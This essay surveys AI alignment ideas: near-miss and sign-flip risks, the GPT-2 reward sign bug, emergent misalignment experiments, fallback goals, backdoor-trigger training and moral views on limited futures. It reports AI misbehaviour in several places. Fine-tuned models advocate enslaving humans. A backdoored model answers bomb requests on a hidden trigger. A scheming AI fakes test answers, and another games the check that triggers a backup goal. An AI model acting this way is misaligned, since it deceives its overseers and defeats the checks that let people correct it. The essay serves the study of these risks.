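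Byrnes's later work focuses more on how an AI's values form. *New version of intro to brain like agi safety* treats the design of an explicit reward function as critical. Another post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers giving AIs something like the drives behind human sociability, in case efforts to stop or pause AI development fail.

Instead of listing values, developers could also point the AI at whatever people are trying to achieve, or would try to achieve if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares think this limits how hard it is to load human values, since developers wouldn't have to identify and weight every desire. They believe humanity could in principle solve the problem one day, but call doing so with today's methods a pipe dream, especially for a company or government racing against others.

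An indirect goal must meet the same conditions as a direct one. The AI needs the right notion of humanity, just as the diamond maximiser needs the right notion of carbon. It also has to consult actual people rather than its own model of them. Soares warns that small flaws in a language model's picture of how humans do philosophy could lead to very different ends. Yudkowsky and Soares think that getting the AI to care about the right notion of what people are trying to do would involve many value-laden concepts. They consider it much more important in practice that the AI lets people change it when they discover a mistake, even if the change greatly alters what it does afterwards.

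## When almost succeeding is worse, and which fallback goals are proposed

If an AI's definition of pleasure picks out circuits that feel nothing, the universe it builds is no better or worse than one full of paperclips. A different mistake could fill the universe with minds that suffer. People who work on reducing suffering call this a near miss, an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds and may turn out worse than an unrelated goal would. If near misses are bad enough and likely enough, aiming at part of what humans value could be a worse gamble than aiming at paperclips.

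### Why an error about minds matters more

Brian Tomasik sets out the argument in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. It rests on three premises:

1. An AI can make paperclips without making anything that suffers.
2. An AI with a goal about human welfare will want there to be minds, perhaps as many as possible.
3. A small error in such a goal can make those minds miserable.

The claim about paperclips is only roughly true. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, lists several ways in which an AI with an arbitrary goal might create suffering. Its robot workers might be able to suffer. It might run detailed simulations of evolution to find out how common aliens are and what they want, and the simulated creatures might have feelings. It might also fight wars with other AIs. But this suffering is a by-product, so the AI gains nothing by creating more of it. An AI whose goal is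 to create as many people as possible, however, will use every star it can reach to make more of them.

The harm a near miss could do depends partly on how many minds the goal calls for. If an AI gives people a billionth of its resources, an error in its idea of a good life affects only that billionth. If its goal is an excellent life for everyone now alive, an error could ruin eight billion lives, which would be horrifying but tiny compared with the harm a superintelligence could do with a galaxy. Near misses are most dangerous with partial goals that have no cap, such as creating as many happy people as possible, but these are also the partial goals that would be most valuable if they worked.

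Tomasik gives two examples of the error. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds creatures with abnormal brains, who live with something like severe depression or schizophrenia. In "SignFlip", the AI has a perfect representation of everything humans value, but a fault puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI tries to make the future as bad as possible by human standards. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. MisconfiguredMinds is a little more plausible and would contain far less suffering per unit of resources, because the AI isn't trying to cause any.

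People make errors like this too. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff told a colleague that a hacker's email was "legitimate" when, by his own account, he had meant to type "illegitimate". Only a reply that was almost right could do the opposite of what he intended. Tomasik points out that a correct reply or gibberish would have been fine.

Different goals are vulnerable to different errors:

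| The AI's goal | If the sign flips | If its idea of a good mind is slightly off |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | It gets rid of paperclips | Nothing changes, since it has no such idea |
| As much pleasure as possible, ignoring pain | It gets rid of pleasure | It may create vast numbers of miserable minds |
| As much pleasure minus pain as possible | It creates as much pain as possible | It may create vast numbers of miserable minds |
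| As little pain as possible | It creates as much pain as possible | It has no reason to create minds at all |

An AI that wanted to eliminate pleasure would probably kill everyone, and the result would be about as valuable as a world full of paperclips. So if the sign flips, a goal that leaves out the badness of pain is safer than a more complete one, though the omission is serious in normal circumstances. Every goal in the table that gives pleasure any positive weight is vulnerable to at least one of the two errors.

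Tomasik also draws a curve of near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research. With no research, developers would build an AI with a goal like maximizing paperclips, and the risk would be close to zero. With perfect research, they would give the AI the goal they intended, and the risk would be zero. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of the peak we are on, so we can't tell from the curve whether more research would raise or lower the risk.

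Even so, Tomasik doesn't conclude that near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid causing the worst agony, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate torture if the results were useful. Many slightly wrong AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than an aligned AI would. The case for fearing near misses therefore depends mostly on SignFlip and any realistic errors that resemble it.

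### Staying away from the worst designs

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky treats the sign flip as a design problem. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If *V* is a complete description of human values, an AI that maximises *V* differs by a single minus sign from one that maximises −*V*. Any hostile agent could also use the description to work out exactly what to threaten the AI with.

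Yudkowsky accepts that we can't keep this kind of distance from ordinary catastrophe, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small change away from one that could destroy it. But with most simple goals, an AI would kill everyone rather than create a fate worse than death. An AI would create such a fate on purpose only if it could identify one, so designers could avoid giving it that ability.

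One possible safeguard is to add a decoy term *W* to the AI's utility function, which ranks someone writing a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If the utility function's sign flips, the AI covers the universe with pieces of paper bearing the code, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would have a reason to write the code if its own utility function didn't condemn it, so it would leave *W* out of any successor it built. A decoy might last longer if it were a harmless event that would occasionally happen anyway.

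Caspar Oesterheld had a similar idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann developed it as a defence against extortion in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An agent adopts an extra goal that nobody else cares about, hoping that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that goal. Nobody suffers if the threatener then carries out the threat.

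Yudkowsky advises against putting complete human values into early AI systems. He thinks these systems should instead carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect that their operators haven't approved. They then wouldn't need a description of what would be worse than death. If they learn from labelled examples, people could label death and everything worse the same way, as "bad".

Readers of the article raised two good objections. An AI that treats death and torture as equally bad would have no preference if it had to choose between them, and it would refuse to help a dying patient who begged to die. It is also hard to see how an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means preferring it to pain.

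The advice is even harder to follow with language models, because they learn about cruelty and despair from human text. Developers can still try to keep this knowledge out of the AI's goals, but a single sign error or change of character might be enough to bring it in.

### The sign error at OpenAI

A sign error of this kind has already happened on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write text that people liked. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the version they used had 774 million parameters. People compared samples of its writing, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and GPT-2 then practised writing text that the second model scored highly. To keep it from drifting into nonsense that happened to score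 well, the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary language:

reward = predicted human rating − β × distance from the original model,

where β sets the size of the penalty.

While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, because the model would have been rewarded for straying as well as for low ratings. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled and the penalty still discouraged straying. GPT-2 kept writing fluent English, while training pushed it towards the text that people would rate worst. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

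The incident supports Yudkowsky's point about labels. The raters had marked one kind of text as especially bad, so the reversed model learned to produce it. The incident also shows that competent people make sign errors and that a reversed system can keep all its other abilities.

It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would end up with reversed values. Anyone who read a few samples would have noticed the error, and fixing it required only changing the code and training again. To cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, an error would have to go undetected in every test and appear only once the AI was too powerful to correct. A superintelligence with a reversed goal might pretend to be normal, but it would have to acquire that goal without showing it early in training, when it was too weak to hide anything.

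### Emergent misalignment

Experiments since 2025 have produced something more like a change of character than a misplaced minus sign. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, in this case on a narrow task. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as one would expect.

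But the fine-tuned model had also changed in ways unrelated to code. Researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to rate the harm in each answer and discard the incoherent ones. The original model gave no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. It suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an annoying husband and declared that AIs should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, a more capable model, the rate was about 50%.

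Betley and colleagues found no comparable effect when they trained models on secure code, or when the user in each example had explicitly asked for insecure code. They suspect that the model picks up on the assistant's apparent intentions in the examples. Quietly sabotaging a user's program shows bad character, and the model seems to learn that character as well as the sabotage.

The effect is fairly easy to reproduce. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four families of models, sampling 30 answers to each of the eight questions, and alignment fell in all four. According to a summary in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, 15.9% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after it learned only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. That case is more worrying than insecure code, because nobody checking the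 training data for harm would have found any.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. Models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.60), even after the researchers controlled for size. We would expect this if good and bad values were close together. However, the researchers warn that some models may be more sensitive to any kind of fine-tuning. Models that start with higher scores also have more room to decline.

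The change also takes a fairly large share of bad training data to produce, and very little further training to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers mixed good code with bad and found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before the model became broadly misaligned. Further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely. They also found a feature inside the model, which they call a "toxic persona", that grew stronger during training on insecure code and then became active in conversations about other things. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The bad character therefore seems to be partly present before fine-tuning brings it out.

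This makes Yudkowsky's worry about neighbouring designs more concrete. A model that has learned what a helpful assistant is like has also learned what a malicious one is like, and training on a narrow task can move it towards the malicious one. But having a bad character is very different from pursuing −*V*. Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and even GPT-4.1 answered about half the questions acceptably. The models also copied recognisable human villains, who want power or revenge. A superintelligence with a villain's character might be much worse than a paperclip maximiser, but it would presumably not try to create as much suffering as physically possible.

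### How bad a near miss would have to be

We can combine these possibilities in a rough calculation on the scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). Suppose that an attempt to load some human value has a 10% chance of producing a future worth 0.5, an 89% chance of producing something worth 0, and a 1% chance of a near miss worth −*X*. Its expected value is

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.89 × 0 − 0.01 × *X* = 0.05 − 0.01*X*.

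Aiming at paperclips gives 0, so the two aims are equally good when *X* is 5. Aiming at the human value is better if the near miss is less bad than that, and aiming at paperclips is better if it is worse. The break-even point also depends on the chance of a near miss, rising to 50 if that chance is 0.1% and falling to 0.5 if it is 10%.

Suffering workers change the break-even point only slightly, since most failed attempts would have them too. If they lower the value of both the paperclip universe and the 89% of failures to −0.02, the break-even point is 5.22 instead of 5.

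*X* depends on how much suffering a near miss would contain and how much that suffering matters. Let *s* be the amount of suffering in the near miss divided by the amount of happiness in the best feasible future, and let *w* be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Then *X* = *s* × *w*. If pain takes no more resources to produce than pleasure, SignFlip could have an *s* of about 1, and anyone with a *w* above 5 should prefer paperclips. In MisconfiguredMinds, *s* might be 0.01, and *w* would have to be above 500 to justify the same preference.

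Classical utilitarians count suffering and happiness equally, so for them SignFlip is worth about −1. *X* would also be roughly −1 if *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) is right that astronomical suffering would be about as severe as extinction. At −1, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of a near miss is above 5%. MacAskill and Moorhouse included a view at the other extreme for illustration, on which the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. Someone who holds that view should refuse even a one in 200,000 chance of that future in return for the expected gain of 0.05.

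If only suffering matters, happy people add no value, so an empty future is at least as good as any other and this scale no longer works. For this case, Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that tries to prevent suffering can remove at most that millionth, but if the sign of its goal flips, it will try to cause suffering and create nearly all the rest. Giving an AI this goal would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of a flip were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern about suffering is harmful overall.

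MacAskill's Saturation View can support the opposite conclusion. If the badness of suffering levels off, a universe of identical miserable minds would be worth only −0.001 in the earlier example with 1,000 types of experience. But MacAskill favours a very high limit, which would make little difference in practice.

Nobody proposes to build a paperclip maximiser, so the choice is between ambitious human goals and more modest ones, such as Yudkowsky's limited tasks. The calculation also gives developers a reason to make *X* smaller. Halving the chance or severity of a near miss is worth the same to someone with a given *X*, whether or not it makes success more likely.

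### Better and worse kinds of misaligned AI

A fallback goal is a goal or disposition chosen so that an AI does less harm if full alignment fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent astronomical suffering, would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people than malicious, and cooperative than uncooperative, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains. Lukas Finnveden gives a longer list in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024):

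- **No spite.** The AI doesn't value frustrating what others want.
- **Diminishing returns to resources.** Each extra galaxy is worth less to the AI than the one before.
- **Porous values.** The AI is open to what others want, including distant civilisations, and they can satisfy it easily.
- **Some concern for humans.** The AI cares enough to leave people a small utopia, the possibility that Christiano and Soares disagreed about.

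Finnveden is optimistic because these dispositions may be easier to get than alignment. Getting something as complex as human values would take a great deal of careful design, but an absence of spite might be common under some kinds of training. Developers could find out by studying how a model's "personality" depends on its training data. As a last resort, they could train several models in different ways, test them all, and release the one with the best dispositions. Finnveden calls this a "hail-mary effort", since the models might realise what the test was for and fake their answers.

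Spite has received the most attention. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by researchers at the same centre, identifies several ways training might produce it. Suppose trainers keep whichever of two agents gets the higher score. An agent can then win by giving up one point to make its rival lose five, so training rewards it for doing harm. If the trainers judge each agent only on its own score, the same move loses it a point. An AI might also learn vengefulness by imitating people, or become spiteful because a reputation for spite makes others give in to it.

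To address these causes, developers could replace zero-sum contests with tasks that teach the same skills, score each agent separately, and remove examples of vengeful behavior from the training data. The main doubt is whether these changes would affect an AI whose alignment had failed. Developers would have to predict which motives training produces early on and how those motives develop into the AI's final goal, and the researchers are not confident that this is possible. They also worry that rivals might exploit an aligned AI known to lack spite, though they think the effect would be small.

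Diminishing returns should make an AI easier to bargain with. Suppose two AIs could fight over the universe, each with an even chance of winning everything or getting nothing. An AI whose utility is proportional to its share will accept a peaceful deal only if it gets more than half. If its utility is instead the square root of its share, it will accept anything above a quarter, because fighting has an expected utility of 0.5 and the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. A deal that left something for humans would then be much more likely.

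Gloor gives a reason to want the opposite. A paperclip maximiser loses paperclips whenever it uses matter for anything else, so it will run few simulations. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip gives up nothing by using the rest of the universe for defences, research and detailed simulations of possible enemies. If these simulations involve minds that suffer, the easily satisfied AI could cause far more suffering than the maximiser. The same is true of an AI with a capped goal whose cap has failed, if its endless checking uses sentient simulations. Gloor allows that an easily satisfied AI may be easier to compromise with. Diminishing returns are therefore preferable if one fears war between AIs more than what a satisfied AI might do with its spare resources.

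### Training a model to fail less badly

Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, describes an attempt at the Center on Long-Term Risk to test whether developers can make a model's bad behaviour less bad without eliminating it. Stastny argues that a scheming AI does well in training because it has a long-term goal, and that almost any long-term goal would have the same effect. Training may therefore not favour an AI that wants only paperclips over one that also wants to hurt people, or the reverse, so developers might be able to choose which they get.

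The experiment used models that refuse dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb, until they see a hidden trigger phrase. Once they see it, they try to help. A second round of training, in which the trigger never appeared, taught the models three preferences:

- refusing is better than giving a useful answer;
- refusing is better than giving a useless answer;
- giving a useless answer is better than giving a useful one.

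The models were also trained to answer harmless requests, so that they wouldn't become useless in general. Each round used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

Ordinary safety training, which taught only refusal, barely changed what the models did when they saw the trigger. The three-part training produced far fewer of the most dangerous answers in all three models tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. The models mostly still tried to answer, but their answers were no use to a bomb-maker. The three-part training also helped against some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. But the models refused slightly less often overall, because the training sometimes rewarded them for answering badly.

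Members of Stastny's audience asked whether this was just alignment under another name, since developers who can get a misaligned model to give harmless answers may be able to align it completely. Stastny was sympathetic, but thought the method might work because the first round of training had fixed whether the models refused and left the quality of their answers open. That would make it a real fallback that works on whatever the AI doesn't much care about. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had installed the bad behaviour themselves. Stastny was unsure what the results meant for a superintelligence, whose long-term goal would be very different from a hidden habit of answering questions about bombs.

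The centre's researchers have also worked on inoculation prompting, a method that applies to emergent misalignment. During training on flawed data, developers add an instruction to produce the flaw, such as a request for insecure code. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. When the developers remove the instruction, most of the bad behaviour disappears. In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English, still in capitals. However, similar instructions can bring the unwanted behaviour back, a problem that later work summarised in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* tries to fix.

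### Backup goals

Gloor suggests giving an AI a second, simpler goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. Oesterheld worked on the same idea, and *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* explains how it might work. An AI would normally have reason to remove any safeguard that interfered with its goal. To avoid this, Oesterheld makes the backup part of the AI's own goal by writing both goals into one utility function, under which the AI pursues the main goal if it passes the check and the backup otherwise. The backup would be cautious. For example, it could make the AI averse to risk, so that the AI preferred compromise to war.

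The check is the weak point. Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 if the main goal passes the check and 10 if the backup takes over. It then gains 90 by making sure the main goal passes, even if that goal is badly wrong. The designers would need a check that the AI couldn't influence, and they would also need to know in advance what failure looked like. If they had missed an error in the main goal, they might well design a check that misses it too.

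The content of the backup goal matters too. An obvious candidate is preventing suffering, and *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* also considers building a "never cause suffering" rule into the AI. But such a rule has to include a description of suffering, which Yudkowsky wants to keep out of early systems. The rule protects against an AI that causes suffering through indifference, but it makes a sign flip more dangerous. Since indifference seems much more likely than a sign flip, the rule could still be worth having, unless one gives the worst outcomes enough weight to outweigh the difference in probability.

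Gloor also suggests using a dummy goal in early research. It should be easy to program, difficult enough for researchers to measure their progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent while pursuing it. This suits an AI whose developers write its goal by hand better than it suits a language model, which may pick up goals that nobody chose.

### Doing what other civilisations would want

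Bostrom proposes an unusual fallback. As Stastny describes it, developers who couldn't specify human values would tell the AI to estimate what distant civilisations want and pursue the average. This might help because some of those civilisations may have solved alignment, and some may value things we value.

For example, suppose the AI considers 100 civilisations. Ten of them kept control of their AIs and want something like flourishing for conscious beings. The other 90 lost control to AIs that each want something different and pointless. If the AI gives each civilisation an equal share of resources, flourishing gets a tenth of the universe and each pointless goal gets a hundredth. If value is proportional to resources and the aliens' idea of flourishing is close to ours, the future is worth about 0.1. The AI's builders would not have had to define flourishing.

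No experiment supports this, and the result depends almost entirely on the guess about other civilisations. If only one in a million keeps control of its AI, the average is nearly all paperclips and their equivalents. The developers would also need to decide what counts as a civilisation and how to weigh one against another, and they would still have to load the goal into the AI.

The AI would also have to work out what many alien minds want. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* warns that modelling other minds is especially dangerous, because the models might themselves suffer and because an AI that understands other agents is better placed to extort them. An AI that knew what many civilisations wanted would also know what they feared, so a flipped sign in its goal would be as dangerous as in an AI with a complete description of human values.

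## Whether any limited outcome is good enough

If value is proportional to resources, a superintelligence that gave people a tenth of the universe would do far better than a paperclip maximiser but would still lose nine tenths of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought use two standards that could help decide whether that is good enough. On their scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, a future above 0.5 is "mostly great" and one above 0.9 is near-best. They chose these cut-offs for convenience, and going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses a cut-off.

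"Mostly great" is a stricter standard than it sounds, because a future meets it only if having that future for certain is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider all the ways the future could go if humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. They call a moral view fussy if very few of these futures (say, under 1%) are mostly great according to it, and easygoing if many are.

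### Why most moral views are fussy

On a linear view, the most value people can get from resources is proportional to the amount they have. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth about one 20-billionth of the best feasible future. Those galaxies contain about 10²² stars, so an ideal society around a single star would be worth about 10⁻²² of that future.

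Using every galaxy would not guarantee a good enough outcome either, because some uses of matter may be far better than others. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect Dostoevsky of exaggerating, and human memories are weak evidence about what other kinds of mind could feel. But even a small chance that some uses are far better greatly lowers the relative value of ordinary ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use of a star is a thousand times as good as an ordinary happy society, and a 90% chance that it is only twice as good. If we hold the value of the ordinary society fixed, the best use is about 102 times as good in expectation. A universe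 full of ordinary happy societies would then be worth about 1% as much as a universe put to its best use.

Linear views can seem fanatical. On a linear view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia around the Sun. This makes it appealing to think that value has an upper limit, and that a happy society of modest size can achieve most of the possible value.

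MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views with a limit are fussy too. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it makes almost no difference to what humanity should do. The universe is probably vast and may contain huge numbers of alien civilisations, so humanity can change the universe's total value only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost linearly with the amount of good. For example, let the value of the universe be 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the amount of good in it, and suppose humanity can raise *x* by at most 0.001. Using half of humanity's resources then achieves 50.01% of the difference it could make, compared with 50% on a linear view.

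The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. It would have to be low enough for a society around one star to get close to it. Such views also need a rule for combining good and bad things, and much depends on which rule.

One rule applies the limit to good things and bad things separately, then subtracts the bad from the good. Let *g* be the number of star systems devoted to good lives and *b* the number devoted to bad ones, and let the value of the future be *g*/(*g* + 1) − *b*/(*b* + 1). A utopia around one star is worth 0.5. A civilisation that fills all 10²² star systems with good lives is worth almost exactly 1. But if one of those systems contains bad lives instead, the value falls to just under 0.5, and the future is no longer mostly great. If a hundred systems are bad, it falls to about 0.01. Such a small fraction matters this much because the value of the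 good lives is already close to its limit, so having vastly more of them can't offset the bad ones. If bad things have a much higher limit than good things, or none at all, an even smaller fraction is enough.

The other rule subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the limit to what remains. A hundred bad systems out of 10²² then make almost no difference, so this view is easygoing. It is the only easygoing kind MacAskill and Moorhouse have found, and they think it has serious problems. If millions of galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by millions of galaxies of happiness, the total would be no better than extinction, but adding one small utopia around a single star would make this future mostly great. If the view also puts no limit on how bad things can get, it may favour extinction, since a small chance of enormous suffering outweighs a large chance of utopia.

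This is a strong argument against assuming that a pleasant future must be close to the best one. But it covers only views that can place every prospect on a single scale, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that a galaxy of strangers and the survival of their own children can't be compared in this way. We may also be unsure which view is right. If we give equal weight to a linear view and two bounded views, MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrative scores for common-sense utopia (0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8) average 0.53, which is just enough to count as mostly great. This average assumes, though, that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. The methods they find more plausible give the linear view more influence, so the utopia would score lower.

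### Three outcomes on four views

Suppose one superintelligence gives people a flourishing society in the solar system and leaves the rest of the universe empty. Another fills the universe with hedonium. A third, whose goal is capped at a million paperclips, makes them and leaves humanity alone. The table shows how each outcome fares on a linear view, on the easygoing bounded view, on a view on which only people now alive matter, and on a view on which preventing suffering matters most.

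| Outcome | Linear | Easygoing bounded | People now alive | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-system society | About 10⁻²² | At least 0.5 | Excellent | Good, if there is little suffering |
| Universe of hedonium | Near 1 if only pleasure matters, perhaps near 0 otherwise | Near 1 if pleasure adds any real value | A disaster | About as good as an empty universe |
| Capped goal, humanity left alone | Perhaps 0.04 to 0.08 | Depends on what people do next | Much like today | Risky, since people may spread suffering |

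The solar-system society does well on every view except the linear one. The Sun's output would give each of the eight billion people now alive more than two thousand times as much power as all of humanity uses today. Some people who focus on suffering would like this outcome because it keeps people in the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, on such a view, settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe however people divided them up, and it might be best to leave most of the cosmos alone.

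On a linear view, the capped goal is far better than the guaranteed paradise, because it leaves humanity free to use the other stars. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Moorhouse, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will be worth 5–10% of the best feasible one in expectation. With an 80% chance of survival, the expected value is 4–8% of the best feasible future. A person who cares only about those now alive would choose the paradise, because a superintelligence with the capped goal does nothing about disease or old age.

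Hedonium kills everyone, which is decisive against it on a view centred on people now alive. On a strict suffering-focused view, there is nothing wrong with the result, since nobody is left to suffer. Suppose that hedonium has only a millionth as much value per star as a good human society. On a linear view, a universe of it scores at most 0.000001. But 10²² stars of hedonium contain as much value as 10¹⁶ human solar systems, so on the easygoing bounded view it surprisingly scores almost 1, well above the solar-system society.

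Anyone who uses a low limit on value to defend a modest human future therefore has to explain why hedonium would not be better. They could say that pleasure without friendship or knowledge is worth nothing. They could also give each kind of good thing its own limit, as MacAskill's Saturation View does, but then a society of human-like people might also reach the limit for only a few kinds.

### Who would settle for what

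Yudkowsky and Soares would not consider it good enough for humanity to keep only the solar system. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they call it a waste of a universe to confine humanity to a terrarium when people could have filled the stars with love and laughter. They compare the terrarium with what humanity could otherwise have had, much as someone with a linear view would.

However, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that alignment need not be perfect to give excellent results, and that people who really understood what they were doing could build an AI with some tolerance for error. It denies only that a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly good future. On this view, a partial goal is not good enough because its results would be terrible, not because they would fall short of the best.

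Hedonists who accept hedonium must also accept the deaths of everyone now alive. Some will reply that this is a terrible loss but the gain is incomparably larger. They should be more troubled by a possibility Häggström raises, that evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. If every sentient being must experience more suffering than pleasure, a superintelligence that had adopted hedonistic utilitarianism would try to exterminate them all.

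Häggström compares Bostrom's use of fractions to defend the Milky Way preserve to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. But he admits he doesn't know what he would choose himself.

Scoring futures as fractions of the best possible one can also make a good future look almost worthless. Suppose a hundred billion people live in the solar system at any one time for a billion years, and each lives happily for a century. That is 10¹⁸ happy lives, about ten million times the number of humans who have ever lived. On a linear view, this future scores about 10⁻²². MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that futures far short of the best could still be wonderful in absolute terms, and they find it counterintuitive that a gamble with a large risk of extinction could be better than such a future.

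Both judgements can be right, because they concern different practical questions. People living in the solar-system society would have good reason to be glad of it, but people choosing whether to build the machine that would confine them there should also consider the alternatives. If the alternative is certain extinction, confinement is better on all four views except, perhaps, the suffering-focused one. If the alternative is a small chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise, the gamble is still better on a linear view, while confinement is better on the easygoing view and the view centred on people now alive.

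### If only exact values will do

A stricter standard would accept only a future shaped by exactly the right values. The case for it rests on value fragility and extremal Goodhart, which imply that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith tests this reasoning by applying it to people. He imagines that you become superintelligent, turn your values into a consistent utility function and rearrange every galaxy to suit it. Your values differ at least slightly from your neighbour's, so if slight differences are fatal under extreme optimisation, your neighbour should expect your future to be as worthless as a paperclip maximiser's.

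Many of the differences between people's values are large. Carlsmith's friends who endorse endless bliss would give up two of the values that Yudkowsky considers essential. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, read the same blogs and reason in similar ways, but taken to the extreme, the first group's values favor a universe of bliss and the second group's favor an empty one. Egoists disagree with everyone, including each other, because each wants good things for themselves.

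The standard is hard to meet even for one person over time. Your values might change a little when you read a book or fall in love. If only exactly your present values will do, you should want to take over the universe now, before they change. Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with such power than an AI that maximizes paperclips. But anyone who uses fragility to reject every AI whose values aren't exactly right needs to explain why the argument doesn't also apply to humans.

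One possible answer is that humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, so they differ from one another much less than AIs differ from humans. Carlsmith grants this, but replies that the extremal Goodhart argument doesn't specify how small a difference in values must be to be safe. If a difference as large as the one between two friends is harmless, the argument is weaker than it looked, and some AIs might also be similar enough to humans to be safe. A pleasure maximiser probably would not be, because it leaves out values that most people hold. Carlsmith's test is therefore a good reason to stop requiring an exact match with human values, but it gives little reason to accept a goal that includes only some of them.

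### Whether people would agree after reflection

People might also disagree less than they seem to. Perhaps Yudkowsky would agree with Carlsmith's friends about boredom if they all thought for long enough and made no mistakes. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine moral convergence in detail and doubt that it will produce a mostly great future. For that to happen, most people with power would have to reach the same moral view, the view would have to be right, and they would have to want to act on it. Today's agreement is weak evidence that this will happen. People with very different values agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and a civilisation that has plenty of both must still decide what to do with them. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views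 may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Superintelligent advisers would correct many factual errors, but people would not necessarily want their advice. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. The advice might also be hard to understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare explaining the results of millions of years of moral reflection to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

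MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth may seem bizarre to most people, and those who learned it might not care. Without such facts, people have nothing outside themselves to converge on. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree, out of an astronomical range of possibilities, on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare relying on shared human preferences for this agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an enormous haystack.

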